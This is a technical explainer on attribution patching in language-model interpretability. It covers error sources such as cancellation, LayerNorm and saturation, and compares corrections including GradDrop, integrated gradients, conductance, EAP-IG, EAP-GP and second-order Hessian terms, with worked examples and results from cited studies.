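Suppose that patching a component changes the metric by +1.0 directly and by −0.8 indirectly, for a total of +0.2. If the linear estimate gets the direct effect right but overestimates the indirect effect by 30%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 1.04 = −0.04, which has the wrong sign and a fifth of the true magnitude. The indirect effect is four times as large as the total, so a 30% error in it becomes a 120% error in the total. A 25% overestimate would have made the estimated total zero.

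This can happen even when neither effect is near a flat region. The gradient along each route may be large and fairly accurate, so this failure is hard to spot by looking for saturation.

Kramár and colleagues found evidence of such cancellation among the neurons of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Barcelona prompt. For three of the worst misses, they divided the size of the neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. This ratio is 5 in the example above. It was 5.35 and 12.2 for two of the three neurons, compared with a median of 0.77 among all neurons that have a direct effect. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of less than 10% in the indirect effect is enough to bring the estimate to zero.

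The other neuron had a ratio of 0, so it had no direct effect to cancel. Several indirect effects may have cancelled each other, but the ratio can't show this. The three neurons are also a selected group, because Kramár and colleagues chose the misses that their repair had corrected most. They ranked neurons by absolute size, so their results show that estimates were too small, but not how often the sign was wrong.

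Their repair, *GradDrop*, interrupts the cancellation by blocking one layer at a time:

1. Choose a layer and run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. This removes every route that passes through the layer.
2. Estimate the effect of every component from the remaining gradient.
3. Repeat this for each of the model's L layers.
4. For each component, add up the absolute values of its L estimates and divide by L − 1.

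The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

If the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one later layer, blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect of 1.0, while blocking any other later layer leaves the estimate at −0.04. In a model with 12 layers, the final score is (1.0 + 10 × 0.04) / 11 = 0.13, much closer to the true size of 0.2 than the original 0.04. With 36 layers, as in the largest Pythia model, the score is only 0.07, because the one informative estimate is averaged with more uninformative ones. GradDrop also discards the sign, so it can move a component up the list for exact measurement but can't show the direction of its effect.

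In tests by Kramár and colleagues, GradDrop either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged. It needs up to L extra backward passes for each pair of prompts, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts. Whether two effects nearly cancel depends heavily on the prompt, so a component that attribution patching misses on one prompt will often show up on others. This makes GradDrop less useful when results are averaged over many prompts.

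However, averaging can also cause cancellation. If a component raises the metric on some prompts and lowers it on others, small errors can reverse the sign of its average estimated effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore average the absolute values of the estimates. This protects against false negatives, but it gives a high score to a component whose true effects average to zero.

Cancellation can also make an estimate too large. In GPT-2 Small, some heads compensate when a researcher removes another head that copies the right name. Nanda expects a linear estimate to miss how these adjustments balance out over the full change. The estimate for the removed head would then probably be large, but it might have the wrong sign. This error is useful for screening because it draws attention to a head whose removal would seem to make little difference.

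### Scores that add up to zero

Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads from it, and again before they compute the logits. The usual operation, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The result depends almost entirely on the vector's direction. Doubling every entry doesn't change the result, so the gradient is zero along the vector, and the gradient-times-input scores of its entries add up to zero. Unless all the scores are zero, some must be negative.

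A vector with two entries, x = 3 and y = 1, shows the problem. Let the metric be f = x/√(x² + y²), which is 0.949 here. Gradient times input gives x a score of 0.095 and y a score of −0.095, which makes them look equally important. But removing x lowers f by 0.949, while removing y raises it by only 0.051. The estimate for x is ten times too small because increasing x mostly makes the vector longer, and dividing by the length cancels most of the increase.

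Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the corresponding result for LayerNorm:

sum of scores before = ε / (variance + ε) × sum of scores after

"Before" and "after" mean the input and output of the LayerNorm, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.00001 and the variance is 1, the total shrinks by a factor of about 100,000. The last LayerNorm of a language model has the same effect. If we score only the direct path from each residual stream term to the logits, the scores sum to nearly zero, even when the model's answer has a much higher logit than the alternatives.

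The scores of all the inputs should add up to roughly the model's output. Ali and colleagues checked this in two trained transformers, one that classified the sentiment of film reviews and one that recognised handwritten digits. For the digits, the sum was almost anticorrelated with the output, so a higher output tended to come with a lower sum.

The paper's remedy is to treat the normalising factor, one over the standard deviation, as a constant during the backward pass and leave the forward pass unchanged. In the small example, dividing by a fixed length of 3.162 gives x a score of 0.949 and y a score of 0. The remedy also treats attention weights as constants, because they too depend on the inputs and distort the total in a similar way.

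To test the scores, they replaced every word of a text with a marker for an unknown word, then restored the words in order of score, highest first. If the scores are good, the model should reach the right answer after only a few words are restored. On one set of film reviews, the probability of the right answer, averaged over the restoration, was 0.847 with ordinary gradient times input. It rose to 0.907 when the normalising factor was held constant, 0.855 when the attention weights were, and 0.908 when both were. Holding the normalising factor constant helped on all nine datasets, which included molecules and images as well as text. Holding only the attention weights constant made the scores slightly worse on two of them.

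### What a constant factor leaves out

Removing a component changes the length of the vector, and so the scale of everything else in it, which the remedy doesn't account for. The table shows how much this matters for four possible components of the vector (3, 1), where each row is a separate case.

| What the component supplies | True change on removal | Ordinary estimate | Estimate with constant length |
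|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | −0.949 | −0.095 | −0.949 |
| (0, 1) | +0.051 | +0.095 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | −0.474 |
| (4, 1.5) | −1.843 | +0.016 | −1.265 |

The component that supplies (1.5, 0.5) points in the same direction as the whole vector, so removing it changes only the vector's length. The ordinary estimate of zero is correct, and the remedy turns it into a false positive. The component that supplies (4, 1.5) is larger than the total because the rest of the network partly cancels it, so removing it reverses the vector's direction. The ordinary estimate for this component is far too small and has the wrong sign, and the remedy corrects the sign.

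Nanda considers the remedy principled if the model doesn't use normalisation as part of its computation, and "pretty broken" if it does. For example, a model might use one component to increase the norm of the residual stream, so that normalisation weakens all the others. Treating the normalisation factor as constant would give that component no credit for this effect.

Kramár and colleagues studied when the remedy helps in a toy model that only rescales a vector to a length of 1. Treating the scaling factor as constant is exact if the replacement vector has the same length as the original. Apart from some unusual cases, it is also more accurate than the ordinary gradient whenever the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, but it is usually less accurate when they are close together. They therefore expect it to help with patching the whole residual stream, but not with patching a single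 head or neuron, which changes the stream only slightly. They didn't test this in a language model, though it fits Nanda's experience with GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching there worked well for most heads but badly for the residual stream, even near the last layer, where he had expected it to be almost perfect.

Treating attention weights as constants gives queries and keys no credit, because they affect the output only through those weights. This treatment avoids misleading gradients from a saturated softmax, but the scores then contain no information about why a head attends where it does.

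Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) carried these rules over to attribution patching in *RelP*, replacing the ordinary gradient with rules designed to preserve the total score from layer to layer. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers, on sentences like the one about John and Mary, the correlation with measured patch effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Kramár and colleagues had thought that large components like these might benefit. But RelP changes several rules at once, so the constant normalising factor may be responsible for only part of the improvement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses these rules to find circuits.

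### Opposite signs in a robot-control model

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared estimated and measured effects in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that control robots using camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instruction in several ways, such as using a synonym, naming an object that wasn't there, or swapping "left" and "right". They then put activations from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one, layer by layer, in the part of each model that generates movements. Their metric was the squared difference between the model's prediction and the target from a recorded demonstration.

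The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the measured effects in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The most striking disagreement in π0.5 came from reversing directions in the instruction. Attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect for this change than for any other, but activation patching found a negative effect. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35, so the estimates were also dozens to hundreds of times too small.

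The reversed directions don't fully explain the poor correlation between the two rankings, which was still only 0.097 without them. The correlation rose from 0.097 to 0.251, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.067).

Wulff and Cangelosi show that the reliability of attribution patching differs between the models, but they offer only tentative reasons. One is that the linear estimate gets worse further from the output because more nonlinear steps lie in between. This would explain why π0.5's early layers had some of the largest underestimates. But they report that, for the other changes to the instruction, the estimates were reasonably good in early layers and fell further short in later ones, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

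Wulff and Cangelosi also suggest a threshold or saturation effect that only reversed directions trigger. Saturation could explain why the estimates were so small, but not why they had the wrong sign. A wrong sign requires the metric to change direction between the two activations. A squared error can do this, as in the example with a peak at 1, so overshooting the target is one possible cause. They didn't measure the error at intermediate points, which would have tested this.

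It is also unclear why the estimates worked so well in GR00T N1.7. The reason may be that its movement generator receives the instruction through separate attention layers, whereas π0.5's shares its attention with the part of the model that processes images and text. But the models differ in other ways too, and comparing two models can't show which difference is responsible.

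## Do integrated gradients solve the problem?

A gradient at one point can't show how the metric behaves between a component's current activation and its replacement. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at many points between the two. If only that component's activation changes, this average gives its exact patch effect. In practice, researchers change all the inputs or components together to save computation, so the scores no longer measure each component's individual patch effect.

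### The average slope along a path

Let F be the model's output, x the actual input and x′ the baseline. The method moves along a straight line from x′ to x, where α is the fraction of the way covered. The score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′). Each input moves at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

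dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′) on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the scores on the right. The scores therefore add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call *completeness*.

A computer has to replace the integral with a finite number of steps. In the earlier sigmoid example, removing a component lowers the score from 6 to −2. Divide this move into four equal parts and take the slope in the middle of each:

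| Score | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the sigmoid | 0.0066 | 0.0452 | 0.1966 | 0.1966 |

The average slope is 0.1113, and multiplying it by −8 gives −0.890. The true change is −0.878, while the estimate from the gradient at 6 alone was −0.020.

Taking the slopes at the end of each part instead (scores of 4, 2, 0 and −2) gives −0.955, an error more than six times as large. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that the original code for EAP-IG, the main version of integrated gradients for finding circuits, samples the slope at the end of each step. Switching to midpoints needs no extra computation, and doubling the number of steps then cuts the error to about a quarter instead of a half.

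A few steps are not enough if the output changes abruptly. Suppose larger weights multiply every score by 10, so the score moves from 60 to −20. The four midpoints are now 50, 30, 10 and −10. These all lie in flat regions, so the estimated change is −0.002, while the true change is almost −1. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the actual change in output, so if they don't, the path needs more steps.

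### Moving one component or all of them

Integrated gradients can recover the patch effect of one component if only that component's activation moves from a to a + δ and the rest of the clean run stays as it is. By completeness, the average gradient along this path, multiplied by δ, is exactly M(a + δ) − M(a). But a single forward pass with the replacement activation measures the same quantity directly, whereas approximating the integral with four steps takes four forward and four backward passes.

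Moving all the inputs or components together takes far less computation, because each backward pass then provides gradients for all of them. The attributions divide the joint effect of the move among them. In the sigmoid example, one component contributes 8 points to the score and the rest of the network contributes −2. Moving both contributions from zero to these values raises the score from 0 to 6 and the output from 0.5 to 0.9975. The average slope is 0.083, so the component gets an attribution of 0.663 and the rest of the network gets −0.166. These add up to the joint effect of 0.4975.

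Removing the component alone lowers the output by 0.878, but integrated gradients along the joint path attribute 0.663 to it. The joint path covers scores between 0 and 6, while removing the component alone takes the score down to −2. More integration steps would not close this gap, because 0.663 is already the exact result of dividing the joint effect along this path.

A component's integrated gradients score also differs from the effect of removing it when components depend on each other. Let the output be x₁ × x₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. Removing either input lowers the output by 1. When both inputs equal α along the path from the baseline, the gradient for each is also α. This averages ½ as α goes from 0 to 1, so each input gets a score of ½. Redundant components split the attribution in a similar way, although removing just one of them changes nothing.

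Integrated gradients can therefore give a high score to a saturated component that a single gradient would miss. But these scores can't replace measured patch effects, even if the integral is exact.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues extended integrated gradients from inputs to hidden units with a score called *conductance*. For a unit with activation y, it is

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα

Conductance multiplies the gradient at each point on the path by the rate at which the unit is changing there. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

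The paper's saturation example amounts to the earlier case of min(1, x) at x = 2, with a hidden unit in place of x. (The paper prints "max", which must be a mistake for "min".) The unit's gradient is 0 at that point, but its conductance from a baseline of zero is 1, which is the whole output.

A simpler way to score a hidden unit is to multiply its total change by its average gradient along the path. This score can be wrong if the unit doesn't change at a steady rate. Suppose a unit's activation y stays at 0 for the first 90% of the path, then rises evenly to 2, and the unit contributes min(y, 1) to the output. Its gradient is 1 for 95% of the path, so it scores 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, although it contributes only 1. A second unit that rises to 1.5 and adds its activation directly to the output would score 1.5 and rank below the first. Conductance gives the correct values of 1 and 1.5.

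*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proves that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks components in the order of their patch effects, while the simpler score does not always do so. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers combine its terms nonlinearly, so the guarantee does not extend to a whole transformer. For example, it does not apply to the product of x₁ and x₂.

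Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception by removing the filters that scored highest. The predicted class changed after 3.7 filters on average, and only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten. They also ranked filters by a score that averages the gradient along the path but ignores how much the filter's output changes. Removing the top ten filters by that score changed the prediction for only five photographs.

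Conductance was worse than gradient times activation at predicting the effect of removing a single filter, but better at finding filters that carry information about a class. Classifiers using only the five filters with the highest conductance distinguished five classes with 69% accuracy, averaged over four sets of classes, compared with 57% for filters chosen by gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the accuracies were 88% and 84%. The more elaborate score may therefore not be better for predicting patch effects.

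### The choice of baseline and path

Integrated gradients always gives a score of zero to an input that equals its baseline, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels score zero even if the model recognises an object by its black parts. Activation patching depends on the reference prompt in the same way, so the result depends partly on which question the researcher is asking.

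The choice of reference input affects which circuit a researcher finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, created reference inputs for GPT-2 Small by adding random noise to the token embeddings. When they varied the strength of the noise from 0.01 to 5, the circuits changed. The overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2.

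The scores also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. For x₁ × x₂, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input ½. If x₁ moves first, its gradient stays 0 because x₂ is still 0, so x₂ gets all the credit, and the reverse happens if x₂ moves first. The scores add up to 1 in every case, so a correct total is no evidence that the credit is divided correctly.

A correct total also does not show that the points on the path are meaningful. The vector halfway between the embeddings of "John" and "Mary" belongs to no word, and the model never receives it in ordinary use. If the model behaves oddly there, the resulting gradients enter the scores even though completeness still holds.

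### Gradients from flat stretches

Miglani and colleagues tested how much the flat part of a path adds to the pixel scores by splitting each path at the point where the raw score for the correct class had made 90% of its rise. By completeness, the pixel scores from the second, flatter part add up to only 10% of the change in output, but individual scores can still be large because those of opposite sign can cancel out.

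The scores from the flat part had an L2 norm 2.5 times as large as those from the steep part in Inception, 1.8 times in ResNet-50 and 1.7 times in VGG-19. The final scores also resembled those from the flat part more closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the steep part.

To compare the quality of the scores, Miglani and colleagues blacked out pixels in two orders, from the highest score down and from the lowest up. Better scores produce a larger area between the two resulting curves. In Inception, the area was 0.284 for the steep part, 0.249 for the whole path and 0.157 for the flat part, and the order was the same in the other two networks. Scores from the steep part also changed less when the researchers added slight noise to the image. Flat stretches therefore add noise to the scores, but leaving them out increased the area by only 11% to 17%.

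Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, weighted each gradient by how fast the output was changing at that point, instead of cutting the path off:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ × dF/dα dα

Flat stretches of the path then have almost no weight. Since the steep part may be short, the method also places more of its steps there. For one photograph, 31 of the 50 steps fell in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2. In another example, 50 steps placed this way produced scores as good as those from 600 evenly spaced steps. In tests on ImageNet photographs that added or deleted pixels in order of their scores, the method did better than ordinary integrated gradients, the cut-off version and two methods with bent paths.

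The extra weight breaks completeness. Walker and colleagues state that their method keeps this property under certain assumptions, but by their formula the scores add up to the integral of (dF/dα)². If an output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5, the scores add up to 0.25 instead of 0.5. The method can also lose the sign of an effect. If a single input steadily lowers the output from 1 to 0, its score is +1. The method may still be useful for highlighting parts of a photograph, but it is unsuitable for estimating patch effects.

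### Finding circuits

Hanna and colleagues combined edge attribution patching with integrated gradients in EAP-IG. The method blends the token embeddings of the clean and reference prompts in several proportions, often five, and runs the model on each blend. The score of a connection from component u to a later component v is the total change in u's activation multiplied by the average gradient of the metric with respect to v's input. Averaging over the blends avoids relying only on the clean run, where the gradient of the KL divergence is zero.

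*Beyond Patching* explains that the blending happens at the input, so all the components change together. EAP-IG also uses a component's total change instead of its change at each step. Its scores therefore need not add up even to the joint effect, and researchers can't use completeness to check whether they have taken enough steps.

Still, EAP-IG usually finds better circuits than a single gradient does. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared the two in Llama-3.2-1B on sentences like the one about John and Mary, using circuits that contained about 70% of the model's components. When everything outside the circuit took its value from the reference prompt, the EAP-IG circuits preserved all of the model's behaviour, whether they consisted of neurons or of whole heads and feed-forward layers. The single-gradient circuits preserved 89% and 96%, respectively. In a much harder test, which set everything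 outside the circuit to zero, the EAP-IG circuits preserved only 24% and 35%, and the single-gradient neuron circuit favoured the wrong name. EAP-IG took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as a single gradient.

Zhang and colleagues argued that the straight path in EAP-IG spends too many of its steps in flat regions, based on the connection whose gradient was near zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method, EAP-GP, bends the path to avoid such regions:

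1. Start at the clean activation.
2. Compute the squared distance between the model's output at this point and its output with the reference activation.
3. Take the gradient of this distance with respect to the activation, and move one unit of length in the direction that reduces the distance fastest.
4. Repeat this for five steps, average the metric's gradient over the points visited, and multiply by the total change in activation.

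(The paper's abstract says that the path follows a difference between gradients, but its equations use the distance between outputs.) Because every step has the same length, even a tiny gradient moves the path out of a flat region. But a gradient of exactly zero, as with a ReLU that is off, gives no direction to move in. The equations also don't force the path to end at the reference activation, so the score is better understood as a way of collecting useful gradients than as an integral between the two prompts.

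Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, including completing names, matching verbs to subjects, naming a capital's country and choosing a later year. They used three GPT-2 models with 32,491 to 2.2 million connections. Faithfulness is the share of the metric's difference between the clean and reference prompts that the circuit preserves. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Small with circuits that leave out 97.5% of the connections.

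| Method | Names: faithfulness | Names: time | Later year: faithfulness | Later year: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

EAP-GP did best on all six tasks. Its largest reported gain over EAP-IG was 17.7 percentage points, on the names task, while its gain on a test of gender stereotypes was about two points. Both methods used five steps, but EAP-GP took almost five times as long because finding each new point requires another forward and backward pass. The comparison doesn't show which method would be better with equal computing time.

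Zhang and colleagues found that EAP-GP sometimes produced less faithful circuits when they used more than five steps, whereas the estimate of an ordinary integral would settle on a fixed value as the steps became finer. They suggest that the path's direction becomes unstable near the reference activation, and that choosing connections by the absolute size of their scores may include some that harm performance.

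### How stable the circuits are

*Demystifying Variance* still described EAP-IG as the state of the art in June 2026, but the circuits EAP-IG finds depend heavily on the sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts for three tasks 100 times and looked for a new circuit each time, in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.56. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

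Some of the instability comes from real differences between prompts, and the gradient approximation adds more. Méloux and colleagues also measured exact patch effects in GPT-2 Small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was about half its mean. For single-gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

The choice of path also changes the circuit. Some versions of EAP-IG blend activations instead of inputs. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, on the task of choosing a later year, Méloux and colleagues compared each circuit with the median circuit from seven settings. The overlap was 0.57 when they blended inputs, 0.10 when they blended activations and 0.42 with a single gradient. Yet all three circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% of the prompts. The circuits had only 16 to 23 connections, so a few changes can change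 the overlap a lot, but a researcher would still get very different answers about which connections matter.

Conductance reduces this instability somewhat. *Demystifying Variance* drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the resulting circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Circuits chosen by conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

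EAP-IG also agrees only partly with exact methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG circuits with those from the exact algorithm of Conmy and colleagues. The overlap was 0.60 in a model with 70 million parameters and 0.28 in one with 1.4 billion. The exact algorithm's result depends on the order in which it removes connections, so it isn't definitive either. But the low overlap means that averaging gradients does not fully reproduce what exact removal would find.

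### One gradient at the midpoint

The simplest path average uses a single gradient, taken halfway between the two activations. If the metric is quadratic along the path, the slope at the halfway point equals the average slope, so the estimate is exact. In the earlier example with a peak at 1, the activation moves from 1.2 to 0 and the slope at the halfway point is 0.8. Multiplying this slope by the activation change of −1.2 gives the true change in the metric, −0.96, whereas the gradient at the start gave an estimate of +0.48.

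For the sigmoid's move from 6 to −2, the halfway point is 2 and the estimate is −0.840, 4% short of the true change. This accuracy depends on the halfway point being in the steep region. If the score starts at 12 instead, the halfway point is 5, and the estimate is −0.093 while the true change is −0.881.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the midpoint gradient in language models in November 2026. They replaced the whole residual stream vector at one position and layer, and measured the change in the logit difference. In the six small models mentioned earlier, the midpoint gradient gave a closer estimate than the starting gradient at 79% to 86% of the places tested, depending on the model. The median ratio of its estimate to the measured effect was between 1.01 and 1.03. These results are averaged over many pairs of prompts, so errors on individual pairs may have cancelled.

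If the researcher uses every pair of prompts in both directions, the starting-point estimate averages the slopes at the two ends. At the last residual stream vector before the logits, its error for small changes should, in theory, be twice as large as the midpoint estimate's and have the opposite sign. Tanyel and Ayvaz found opposite signs there in 880 of 882 cases, with a median ratio of midpoint error to starting-point error of −0.52. A weighted average, with one third of the weight on the starting-point estimate and two thirds on the midpoint estimate, should therefore cancel most of the error. It was more accurate than either estimate alone in all but three cases.

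This relationship fails for large moves through a saturated region. For the sigmoid's move from 6 to −2, the two-ended estimate is −0.430 and the midpoint estimate is −0.840. Both are too small in magnitude, so their weighted average, −0.703, is worse than the midpoint alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz used the logit difference, which avoids saturation in the final softmax, so their results do not show that the midpoint would work as well for probabilities.

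The midpoint gradient also takes more computation than it may seem to. For each component, a researcher has to set the activation to its midpoint, rerun the rest of the network and then run a backward pass. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this because they wanted to predict the effect of every possible direction within a vector. For a single patch effect, one forward pass with the full replacement is exact and takes less computation. Blending the two prompts halfway gives gradients for all the components in one backward pass, but this is single-step EAP-IG, which moves all the components together again.

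## How large are the errors in language models, and what corrects them?

Researchers have measured errors in attribution patching ranging from under 2% to almost 70%. Most of this spread comes from differences in what they patched, which prompts they used and how they averaged the errors.

Zhang and Wang made the broadest comparison in June 2026, using models from five families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The models completed sentences like the one about John and Mary, named a year later than the one in the prompt, or completed factual statements. The metric was the log probability of the correct next token. For each prompt set, Zhang and Wang took the five attention heads with the largest patch effects, averaged the absolute errors of the estimates, and divided by the range of the true effects. If the true effects range from −0.2 to 0.8, an average error of 0.18 is reported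 as 18%.

| Model | Names | Later year | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 18.1% | 44.1% | not tested |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | not tested | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | not tested | not tested | 60.8% |

The errors don't clearly grow or shrink with model size. The facts task gave the largest errors in every model that completed it, but the reference prompt may be part of the reason. For facts and years, that prompt had a random token in third position, which is a cruder change than swapping two names.

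The linear approximation may not cause all of this error either. Integrated gradients along a path that moves one head at a time should recover that head's exact effect, given enough steps. But with ten steps, the error on facts fell only from 69% to 64% in Pythia-410M and from 52% to 41% in Gemma-2-2B. On names in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. The metric may change too abruptly along these paths for 35 steps to capture, or the estimates and measurements may differ for some other reason. Zhang and Wang don't explain the discrepancy, so the largest figures in the table may overstate the gradient's error. On names in the other small models, ten steps reduced the error to between 3% and 7%, as expected.

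### Typical components and important ones

The errors look very different for a typical component. The table below gives the median error over all the components and prompts Zhang and Wang measured, as a range across models, and the error after a correction described later.

| What they patched | Median error | After one correction step |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
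| Output of a neuron | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| Input of a neuron | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Output of a whole feed-forward layer (Qwen only) | 46% | 16% |
| Whole residual stream at one position | 42–45% | 14% |

Smaller pieces usually have smaller errors. Zhang and Wang used an auxiliary network to split the residual stream at two layers of GPT-2 Small into about 2,500 active directions. The estimated effects of these directions correlated with the measured effects at 0.9996 or higher. Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimated the effects of single neurons in Gemma-2-9B and found a total error of 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect. They also used the logit difference, which avoids the flat region of the final softmax.

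Larger errors in size don't always mean a worse ranking. Zhang and Wang ranked the heads by their average estimate over all prompts and compared this order with the true one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of heads is in the right order and 0 if half the pairs are. It ranged from 0.35 for names in Pythia-410M, where about two thirds of pairs were in the right order, to 0.72 for facts in Gemma-2-2B, where 86% were. Yet the top-five error was smaller in the first case (22%) than in the second (52%).

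Estimates identify the most important heads less reliably on single prompts than on average. For facts in Gemma-2-2B, the five heads with the largest average estimates were also the five with the largest average effects. On a single prompt, however, the top five estimates included an average of 47% of the true top five, and 31% in Pythia-410M. On the names task, the overlap was between 78% and 88%.

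### One head in GPT-2 Small

A good ranking can still leave out an important component, such as L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) of GPT-2 Small, which detects repeated tokens. In the sentence about John and Mary, the model has to detect that "John" has appeared twice to answer "Mary".

Over 50 such prompts, the head had an average patch effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174, 4.4 times too small, and ranked the head 27th. The estimated top 20 included the other 19 heads in the true top 20, so by that measure the ranking was 95% correct. But a researcher who kept only the estimated top 20 would have missed the part of the mechanism that detects the repetition.

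Zhang and Wang consider this case typical. They say attribution patching tends to underestimate heads with large activations, because swapping the names changes those activations a lot and takes the metric far from the point where the gradient applies.

### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the part of the network after the patched component. Earlier work by Kramár and colleagues emphasised the nonlinearity that a component feeds into directly, especially the softmax after a query or key.

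Zhang and Wang's main evidence is that, for a neuron with input z and activation function f, the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's curvature, f″(z), and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates by adding ½f″(z)δ² produced errors of more than 750%, much larger than the errors without the correction.

But the comparison has a flaw. If a is the neuron's output and m is the metric as a function of a, the curvature of the metric with respect to z is

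m′(a) × f″(z) + m″(a) × f′(z)²

The first term comes from the neuron's own activation function and the second from the network after it. The correction that Zhang and Wang tested leaves out m′(a), which converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in the metric. If the rest of the network were linear and multiplied the neuron's output by 0.1, all the error would be local, but their local correction would be ten times too large. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about where the error comes from.

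Their measurements include a better test. Replacing a neuron's input with its reference value has the same effect as replacing its output, because the input determines the output. The two estimates of that effect differ only because the input estimate treats the neuron's activation function as a straight line. In Pythia-2.8B, with equal numbers of measurements, the median error was 35% for inputs and 6% for outputs. So for a typical neuron, most of the error in the input estimate comes from the neuron's own activation function, which is the opposite of the general conclusion. Kramár and colleagues patched neurons' outputs for this reason.

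For attention heads, the diagnosis is true almost by construction. Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, after its softmax had already set the attention weights. The head's own softmax therefore couldn't contribute any error, so all of it had to arise later in the network. Saturation in the softmaxes of later heads may have caused part of the error they measured.

They compared their correction with AtP*, the repaired method of Kramár and colleagues, which they rebuilt from its published description. In Pythia-410M, the rebuilt AtP* lowered the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while their own correction lowered it to 1.0%. However, the rebuilt version changes how the backward pass treats the softmax, whereas the original recomputes the attention weights for each replaced query or key. The comparison suggests that later softmaxes cause some of the error in head outputs, but it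 doesn't test the original AtP* where it should help most.

The two accounts therefore conflict less than they appear to. Kramár and colleagues explain why queries and keys have misleadingly small gradients, and Zhang and Wang's results don't contradict this. Zhang and Wang are right that correcting the error from the next step leaves the errors from all later steps, and their measurements show that these can be large for head outputs.

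### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang's remedy is to add the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, to the linear estimate. The Hessian H has 4,096 entries for a head with 64 numbers in its output, and many more for larger components. Computing all of them is unnecessary, since the formula needs only the product of H and δ, called a Hessian-vector product:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards to get the gradient, and keep the record of how the computer calculated it.
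2. Multiply the gradient by δ, which gives the ordinary linear estimate as a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation. The result is Hδ.
4. Multiply Hδ by δ and halve it.

This takes one more backward pass than the linear estimate. It doesn't help much if the curvature changes along the path, so Zhang and Wang also divide the change into K equal steps and recompute both the gradient and the curvature at the start of each. In theory, doubling K cuts the error bound to a quarter.

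Moving the sigmoid's input from 6 to −2 shows why several steps help. The true change is −0.878. One step gives −0.098, because both the slope and the curvature at 6 are tiny. Two steps give −1.089, which overshoots because the second step begins at a score of 2, where the curve bends sharply, and the estimate assumes that it keeps bending at the same rate. Four steps give −0.949 and eight give −0.894.

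| Model and task | Linear estimate | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, later year | 7.4% | 0.6% | not tested |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

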